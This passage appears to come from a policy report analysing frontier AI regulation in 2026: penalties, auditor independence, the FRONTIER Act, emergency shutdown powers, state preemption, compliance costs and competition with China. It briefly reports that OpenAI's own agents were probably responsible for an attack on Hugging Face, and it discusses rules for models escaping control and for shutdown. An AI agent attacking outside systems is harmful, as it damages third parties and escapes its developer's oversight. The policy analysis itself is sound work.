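The penalties differ much more than the duties do. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of tests. The European Commission could fine it up to $1.5 billion. California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, so it would take at least 300 violations for the fines to cancel the gain. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine, which makes the Californian law resemble a pledge with better disclosure.

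Large fines don't help if companies can't tell what the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The scope of that duty depends on a single disputed definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. It favours interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report even when they may not have to.

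### Who pays the auditor?

In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with Californian law must register with the state. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Organisations can also apply for a higher, government-recognised status as independent verification organisations.

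But no developer has to hire one. The main incentive is that an audit can help reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm. Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts what else the state should do. Their recommendations, which he published on 18 November, would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for every company, so developers would no longer choose their own.

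Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this is to avoid. It used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use, and OpenAI paid for them (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). Few nonprofits could easily afford that bill, so an evaluator may be unable to investigate a company without depending on it for funding.

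The FRONTIER Act would ban auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar developers from making payment depend on the result. That would stop the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer could still choose its auditor and hire a more agreeable one the following year. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone else select them. For example, five developers could each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and a regulator could assign each company an auditor paid from it. The developers would still bear the cost, but an auditor wouldn't lose work for displeasing a developer.

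Khan also questions whether private auditors are needed. The United States relies on accredited private assessors for cloud services because there are too many for the government to check itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. The work would grow as companies released more versions and used more models internally, and Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors might then make sense. The greatest difficulty would be hiring, because CAISI would need people who have worked at frontier companies, which pay far more than the government.

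An independent audit can still be too narrow. Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or whether the passages it removed were really trade secrets. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves even more unchecked. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises the companies' compliance with it.

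### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after publishing a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft had included protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the nine sections of the July bill does. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below:

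- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially changed model, and would report serious incidents to the government.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
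- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess it continuously and report to the government at least every six months.

The bill is better than a rule that covers only releases because it also covers internal use. A framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and the verification organisations would also examine those risks.

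The reporting rule would have made only a limited difference in the Hugging Face attack. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so its deadline would have been 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A rule on how quickly developers must detect incidents would have helped more.

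Two details could matter a great deal. The first is the standard that verification organisations would apply, which would accept a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $60 billion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the harm. The model would meet the standard without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, 30 times its cost. The standard also lets benefits to a developer's customers offset harm to people who never used the model, and protecting those people was one of the reasons for wanting a law.

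The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If small models trained on a large one's answers, as in the Kestrel example, became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Violations of the reporting, audit and verification duties would cost up to $1 million a day. The company in the example, which gains $300 million by skipping a month of tests, would be fined up to $30 million for 30 days of violation, a tenth of its gain. But the federal attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance with the transparency and audit rules, and a company that ignored the order would face more serious consequences than the fine.

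### Who could stop a release?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require developers to pass a government test. The House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escaped its developer's or user's control.

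The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the procedure. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could halt a training run.

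These emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the government as well as the companies. If officials are informally deciding who may have the newest models, as press reports in 2026 suggested, they would have to put their reasons in writing and defend them in court whenever they restricted a model because of such a risk.

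An emergency power works only if someone recognises the emergency. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have such an organisation. For other developers, the government would depend mostly on what they reported and what its own staff happened to find.

Josh Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, takes the opposite approach and would put every covered model through a 30-day National Security Agency review before release. The developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

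OpenAI's June blueprint would also make a government evaluation compulsory, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not approve or block a release, and a developer that disagreed would only have to publish the findings and its response. Khan describes this as a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. For ordinary risks, bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits might make companies listen. For a catastrophe, they are a poor substitute for the power to stop a release, because damages paid afterwards don't undo the harm. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which strengthened its support for regulation in general but did not by itself give CAISI a veto.

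Under both proposals, a shortage of government staff would automatically favour developers. If an agency could complete two evaluations a month and four companies submitted models at once, two models would go on sale without a completed evaluation. Companies might learn to submit at busy times. Khan would prefer a limited extension when the government is late. That would put more pressure on the agency, since the companies it was delaying would complain to Congress, but a badly funded agency could hold up harmless models for months.

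Anthropic has proposed stronger powers than OpenAI. Its June 2026 framework, which Khan compares with the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Its October draft bill would let a judge halt a model. A judge is harder for a president or a company to pressure than an agency head, and both sides could present evidence. But courts are usually slow and few judges know much about AI, so a judge might have to choose between two sets of experts while the model was already in use.

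The voluntary executive order of 2 June 2026 grants none of these powers. A company that refused to give the government early access would not be breaking it.

California may go further than any of these. Newsom's experts recommended that the state be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies have verified procedures for carrying out the order. They also want the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement. Representative Ted Lieu plans a federal AI Kill Switch Act with a similar shutdown power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A shutdown order would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't switch off other people's copies.

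### Should federal law override the states?

Most federal proposals also have to settle whether they would override state laws, a question known as preemption. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI models for three years, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the suspension.

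The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. These obligations are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Trahan's summary lists all three laws as targets. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

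On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, developers in that state would have to meet the 24-hour deadline under the rewrite, whereas only the federal deadline would apply under the July bill.

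Real laws are harder to rank. California's normal 15-day deadline is weaker than the 72 hours in July's FRONTIER Act, but California protects whistleblowers and the bill doesn't. If a court compared the two provision by provision, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower protections. If it compared them as a whole, it would have to decide whether those protections outweigh the slower deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the related question of who would decide that a state law is "more protective".

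Three speakers set out the main positions on federal preemption at a conference on 1 December, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wanted a single national standard, arguing that states might define AI products differently and that conflicting rules would be hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed broad preemption and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way.

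Schruers's point about small businesses is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do can afford lawyers in three states. His concern about definitions is more serious. If one state counted an update as a new model and another didn't, a developer would have to follow the stricter rule everywhere or release different versions in different states. But states have so far copied a good deal from each other's frontier laws, including the 10^26 threshold.

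The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override some conflicting state laws. Butler's group replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and Butler had earlier said the same about the president.

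Political pressure has been more effective than these legal theories. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent, but then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". It died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring it back.

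### What if the duties arrive before the methods?

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects most strongly to the order of steps in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can override state laws in a single sentence, but it will take years to develop tests for loss of control, agree on what counts as a severe risk, and train and certify enough assessors. If Congress overrode the state laws first, they would be gone before the federal system worked.

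The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem, because California's duty to publish and follow a framework could lapse a year before the federal one began. If Congress passed the July bill on 1 March 2027 and its limits on state law took effect at once, developers would have to report on new models from the start, but large developers would not need a published framework or an audit until March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to write the rules for licensing verification organisations. If it granted the first licence at the end of November, the very large developers would have until November 2028 to hire a licensed organisation. Floor preemption might prevent the gap, and so could a clause that kept state laws in force until the federal duties started.

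Khan is also concerned about who would write the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies, using data they supply. Even a neutral statute could then depend on benchmarks industry had shaped. The companies have much of the expertise, so CAISI can't ignore them, but Khan wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate those methods, and keep the final decision for itself.

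Settling definitions can take as long as settling methods. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't decided which incidents they must report. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this delay by defining critical safety incidents in its text, though the definition uses the term "loss of control" without explaining it.

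In the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law, Singer and colleagues defend a different way to handle the same uncertainty. The law combines company-designed safeguards, disclosure and government checks, an approach called "trust but verify" that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined. Legislators can write better rules using the evidence that companies disclose. The duty to disclose can start before experts agree on the right tests, because a company can report what it did even if they later decide it should have done something else.

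This is a good answer to Khan's point about sequence, and Khan agrees that disclosure is the part that could start soonest. But it depends on the checks happening, and California's are still weak, so for now the state mostly has to trust developers. No developer has to hire an auditor, and the registration rules for auditors don't apply until 2029 unless the state speeds them up. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

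The study's contributors know the subject well, and three have since moved to organisations with an interest in it. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser works at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the study before they moved.

Disclosure also can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A company could honestly report that its safeguards had failed, release the model the same day and still comply with a law that required only reports. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would partly fill that gap. They need less measurement than a test that every model must pass, because the Secretary would have to judge only the few models that looked most dangerous. Legislators could therefore start with disclosure, audits and an emergency power, then add compulsory government tests for each danger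 as reliable methods appeared. Tests of hacking ability would probably come first, since CAISI and UK AISI already run them.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's rewrite, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Her version would change the preemption clause, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement.

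Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trahan may therefore need Republican support of the kind that Obernolte brought to the original.

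Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. In California, the most ambitious recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide how hard to push for them.

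## What would the commitments cost, and who would pay?

In June 2026 two trade associations asked the governor of Illinois to veto the state's frontier law, SB 315, mainly because it requires audits and, they said, there were no qualified auditors or accepted standards for them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. Both associations also objected to the cost. Writing for NetChoice, Bos (2026) said in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that each dollar spent on compliance is "a dollar not spent on advancing AI capabilities and safety research". She also warned that unpredictable costs would put off investors and that start-ups would suffer more than large companies.

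The other letter came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warned of "significant compliance burdens without corresponding public benefit".

SB 315 became law anyway. Neither letter estimated what an audit would cost. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes a similar complaint about opponents of state AI laws in general and calls the costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies.

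Binding commitments would require companies to run tests, pay for paperwork and audits, sometimes delay selling a new model, and move money from products to research. The delays and research could cost a hundred times as much as the tests and audits, although the two letters were mainly about audits.

### Running the tests

The few public figures suggest that testing costs millions of dollars a year rather than hundreds of millions. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker thought that thorough and timely evaluations of new capabilities might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens. CAISI currently gets $10 million a year for all its work, and Khan reads the June draft of the federal bill as implying about $100 million.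 Five frontier developers splitting that equally would each pay $20 million.

Khan expects computing power to be a smaller problem than staff, because running a finished model takes much less of it than training one. Some tests also need classified computer systems. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, a total of two person-years. At a hypothetical but plausible $500,000 per person per year, their time would cost $1 million.

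Writing new tests can cost more than running them. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 software tasks that each take a skilled person 200 hours, and pays three people $150 an hour to attempt each one to confirm how long it takes. That costs $4.5 million before any model has tried the tasks. But the evaluator could then use them on every developer's models, so it makes sense for developers to share the cost.

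Tests of the newest abilities are the most expensive. The FAR.AI speaker pointed out that the cost of running a model with a given ability usually falls soon after the ability appears. An evaluator could save money by waiting, but by then many more people could afford to use the ability.

### Paperwork and audits

Most published estimates of compliance costs are for other kinds of rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. These figures are hard to apply to a frontier model. For one that cost €1 billion to develop, €400,000 would be 0.04% of the cost, while 17% would be €170 million. The two maximums are equal only for a product that costs about €2.4 million to develop, far less than a frontier model.

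Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that a California privacy rule on algorithms will cost businesses over half a billion dollars. But that rule applies to companies that use AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and employment, and has little to do with frontier developers testing whether their models can help users with pathogens.

Suppose an audit of a frontier developer costs $5 million. NetChoice's objection is correct if the company has a fixed research budget that must pay for the audit. But Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. If a company with its research budget split that way cut all its research by the same percentage to pay for the audit, safety research would lose $300,000 and other research would lose $4.7 million.

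A $5 million audit would cost more than the maximum penalty for skipping it, which Bos puts at $3 million. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip the audit and pay the fine, unless it expected further penalties or bad publicity. So the cost of a duty affects how large the penalty for ignoring it has to be.

The trade associations' main argument is stronger. They say that companies could pay for an audit and learn little from it if nobody licenses frontier AI auditors and there are no accepted standards for them to apply. CCIA wanted Illinois to first study whether suitable auditors exist, as Virginia is doing. If suitable auditors are scarce when the duty begins, they can also charge high prices, because developers will be legally required to hire them.

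In reply, *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that developers and auditors have time to prepare, since the audit requirement starts only in 2028, and that the law will help create the missing expertise. The second point is persuasive because few people would train as frontier AI auditors if no company had to hire one. But the first audits may still be expensive relative to how much they reveal.

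### What does a month's delay cost?

If a company earns $10 billion a year and expects a new model to add 20%, or $2 billion, a month's delay defers about $167 million in revenue. That is more than 400 times METR's token bill and far more than most test budgets.

How much of that the company loses for good depends on its later releases. If the model's successor comes out on its original date, the delayed model spends one month less on the market and the company never gets the $167 million. If all later releases move back a month too, the company earns the same money a month later. At 10% interest, receiving the model's first $2 billion a month late costs about $17 million. Neither figure accounts for the cost of serving customers or the loss of customers who go to a rival during the delay.

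If testing delays a release by a month, customers also wait a month for any benefits from the model, such as saving time or finding a disease earlier.

A company can therefore benefit from paying more for faster testing. In this example, a week is worth about $38 million in revenue. If another $5 million for testers shortened the wait by a week, the company could pay all of it and still make money, even after the cost of serving customers. Under Gottheimer's bill, companies would have less reason to contribute because they could release a model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

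Many of the existing and proposed duties impose no waiting period. California and New York don't make developers wait for approval, and the FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its report the day it released the model. Gottheimer's 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension, could defer up to $333 million in the example. The delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with other work the company had to do before launch.

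### Money moved to research

Requiring companies to fund a large amount of safety research could cost more than the tests, audits and delay combined. On the rough estimates given earlier, Anthropic's safety work uses $300–450 million of compute a quarter. Raising its share of research compute from 6% to a third, the proportion Bengio and colleagues wanted, would take another $1.4–2 billion a quarter from other research. That is more than $5 billion a year for one company, though the comparison is as loose as before.

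The AI Futures Project's starting minimum of 5% of all compute would cost Anthropic much less. It comes to about $500 million a quarter, $50–200 million more than the company may already spend.

Moving staff and computers to safety research differs from paying an auditor because the company still owns the computers and gets research in return. It gives up the product improvements that its staff would otherwise have made. Some safety research also improves products, so the net cost would be lower than the value of the resources moved, but nobody knows by how much.

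### The $600 billion estimate

By far the largest figure in this debate comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

Wagener expected $39 billion of this to come from cheaper contractors. CCIA's own research had found that AI made the workers who used it 15% more productive. He assumed that preemption would increase AI use by 20%, which gives a 3% productivity gain (0.15 × 0.20), and applied that to $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years.

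The other $561 billion would come from extra tax. Wagener started from a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise America's GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He calculated the extra output for each year, about $3.2 trillion over the decade, and counted 17.3% of it as federal revenue.

However, Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, and Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His calculation works only if AI adds nothing to growth while state laws remain in force. Elsewhere in the article, he makes the weaker claim that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption. If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's effect on growth, the extra tax would be about $56 billion.

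The total also depends heavily on the assumptions. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion. That version assumed a 25% productivity gain, so savings on contractors were higher, at $65 billion, but it also assumed that AI would add a constant $120 billion a year to GDP, which produced only $204 billion in tax. Broadband Breakfast noted that the $600 billion figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate.

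Even a sound version of this estimate would be little help in judging the cost of safety testing, because it covers every kind of state AI law. Wagener counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated in July, before California passed its frontier AI law.

### Do fixed costs protect the largest companies?

An audit costs roughly the same whether a developer has ten customers or ten million, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. If that share is large enough, requiring audits could protect the leading developers from new competitors.

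Legislators usually respond to concerns about start-ups, such as Bos's, with size thresholds. The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Roll Call reported that the June draft of the federal bill also set its threshold at $500 million. The July version, the FRONTIER Act, lowered the revenue threshold for "large" developers to $50 million but added a second threshold of $1 billion in AI spending.

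For a company exactly at both July thresholds, one $5 million audit is 10% of revenue but only 0.5% of AI spending. Both thresholds are three-year totals but the audit is annual, so the table shows what three audits would cost companies at different thresholds, assuming they stayed the same size.

| Threshold | Three $5 million audits as a share |
|---|---|
| Illinois: $500 million in revenue a year | 1% of revenue |
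| FRONTIER Act, large: $50 million in revenue over three years | 30% of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large: $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 1.5% of spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: $5 billion in revenue over three years | 0.3% of revenue |

A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending depends almost entirely on investors, who have already put in about $950 million. Another $15 million, though equal to 30% of revenue, is unlikely to change the investors' minds. Chips and staff are much bigger obstacles for this company than audits.

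Thresholds don't fully answer the objection, because a successful challenger eventually crosses them. Khan compares audits and government tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets as it enters the frontier tier. Once the FRONTIER Act's duties were in force, a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. A company just below the revenue threshold might put off a $2 million contract if the added revenue would trigger a $5 million audit.

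Delay could be a bigger problem for challengers. An established developer can keep selling its old model while the government reviews the new one, but a start-up waiting to release its first product has nothing to sell. If it spends $50 million a month, a 30-day review uses up that much of its cash. A legislature could probably help new competitors more by giving their models priority in the review queue than by making audits cheaper.

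Raising the thresholds could also leave dangerous models unaudited. Under the July bill, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would not count as "large", so it would not need an audit however dangerous its internal models were. A threshold based only on spending would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover start-ups that hadn't yet earned anything.

Companies' positions on Illinois's law provide mixed evidence about whether audits entrench leading developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, as one would expect if audits protect them. But CCIA, whose members include some of the largest companies in the industry, opposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have supported the bill because they thought it was right, or because they already did most of what it required.

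Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would largely remove the advantage of size. If frontier developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, the amount Khan associates with the June draft. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, and one with $50 billion would pay $50 million. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

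### Who pays the evaluators?

If each developer pays its own evaluator, taxpayers save money but the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy. Keith reported that Utah legislators are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent this conflict of interest without expanding government.

Evaluators depend on AI companies for access as well as money. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes a passage that METR had on its website some years ago, describing how companies had given it access to non-public models and free computing power. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* still lists its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. Even an evaluator that accepts no payment needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that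 because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

A legal right of access would make evaluators more independent even if developers kept paying them. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors timely access to the records, staff and systems they need, so a developer could not lawfully withhold an embarrassing document from its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several further protections:

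- Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.
- A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies.

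They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, trusts competition more. It supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations partly because the government could revoke a verifier's licence for inadequate work, which would give verifiers a reason not to be too lenient.

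That threat may be too weak when failures are rare. Suppose a verifier earns $50 million a year, $10 million of it from one developer. If it writes a critical report, it loses that client. If it writes a lenient one, it keeps the client, but loses its licence and all its income if the model fails. Counting only one year's income, the verifier is better off financially being honest if the chance of failure is above 20%. For a catastrophe with a 1% chance, the expected loss from leniency is only $500,000. The verifier's staff may still report honestly, but in this example the verifier would lose money by it.

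The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would help somewhat to keep verifiers independent. If a model later failed, its verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer hadn't acted. The government could also revoke a licence for misleading or careless work even if no model had failed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. But verifiers may have only a few very large developers to work for, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large share of its income.

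It might be better for insurers to pay the auditors. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents loses money if an auditor is too lenient, so it wants an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurance policies cover and to require explicit coverage from the developers they buy from. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster does $1 billion or $100 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst cases.

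Rotating auditors, as Khan suggests, would cost more than keeping the same one. Suppose $2 million of a new auditor's first $5 million bill covers learning how the company works. Changing auditors every year would then add $2 million a year, and changing every five years would add an average of $400,000 a year. Even the yearly change would cost less than half of the roughly $5.5 million in revenue that a one-day delay to the new model would defer in the earlier example.

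## Would binding commitments cost a company or a country its lead?

A developer that holds back a finished model for testing gives its rivals time to catch up. Opponents of binding commitments worry that individual companies and the United States could lose their lead this way. The two cases differ because a US law can make every American developer wait, while a Chinese developer may be free to carry on.

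Josh Gottheimer's bill is a good test case because its government review would normally delay each release by 30 days. Many of the other proposed duties impose no waiting period, so they could make a company lose its lead only through the money and staff they require.

### When every rival has to wait

The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since a rival overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks.

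Suppose a new model would normally lead for seven weeks (49 days). If only its developer has to wait 30 days for a review, the lead shrinks to 19 days, a loss of about 60%. If every developer has to wait 30 days, the model that overtakes it also arrives 30 days late, so the first model keeps its full 49-day lead.

Developers race because a company that is careful alone can fall behind its rivals. Binding them all to the same duty removes much of that disadvantage, which gives a company a reason to ask for a law even if it would never accept the same delay on its own. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

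Relative positions would still change a little. A company that already tests for a month would lose almost nothing, while one that tests for a week would lose about three weeks. Uneven treatment would matter more. If the agency took 30 days over one company's model and 60 over another's, the second company would lose a month to its rival. A developer just below the law's threshold would not have to wait at all.

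Falling from first place on an index also does less harm than one might infer from the seven-week figure. A bank that has built its software around one model is unlikely to switch every time another scores higher. Companies can also recover quickly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by late November Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on another index. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have been further ahead without the suspension.

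### Why a fixed delay doesn't add up

A mandatory 30-day wait before each release would make a developer fall another month behind each time only if it stopped work on the next model during the wait. The table follows a hypothetical developer that needs four months to build each model.

| Model | Release date with no review | With a one-month review | If work on the next model also stops during the review |
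|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2027 | February 2027 | February 2027 |
| Second | May 2027 | June 2027 | July 2027 |
| Third | September 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| Tenth | January 2030 | February 2030 | November 2030 |

With an ordinary review, the tenth model comes out one month late, just like the first. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-month delay lowers the best released model's score by about 1.2 points at any given time but doesn't change the rate of progress.

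In the last column, each model takes five months instead of four. Progress falls from 14 points a year to about 11, and the tenth model is ten months late. This is an extreme case, because the company's engineers could keep using older models during the review. But it would become more realistic if developers relied on each new model to help build the next one. A rule on internal use could therefore slow a company far more than a rule on releases, unless it allowed limited use after a basic check.

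Even an ordinary review might slow progress slightly. The developer gets paid later, which leaves less money for chips in the meantime, and it waits longer to learn from customers.

### How far behind is China?

Commentators often judge Chinese AI by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, so a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead.

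But open-weight models are only a rough stand-in for China. Google and OpenAI have released some too, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. The four-month figure may also understate how far open models lag. Epoch measured their average gap as 8 points on its index, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps.

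Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates are close to this:

- 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests.
- CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind.
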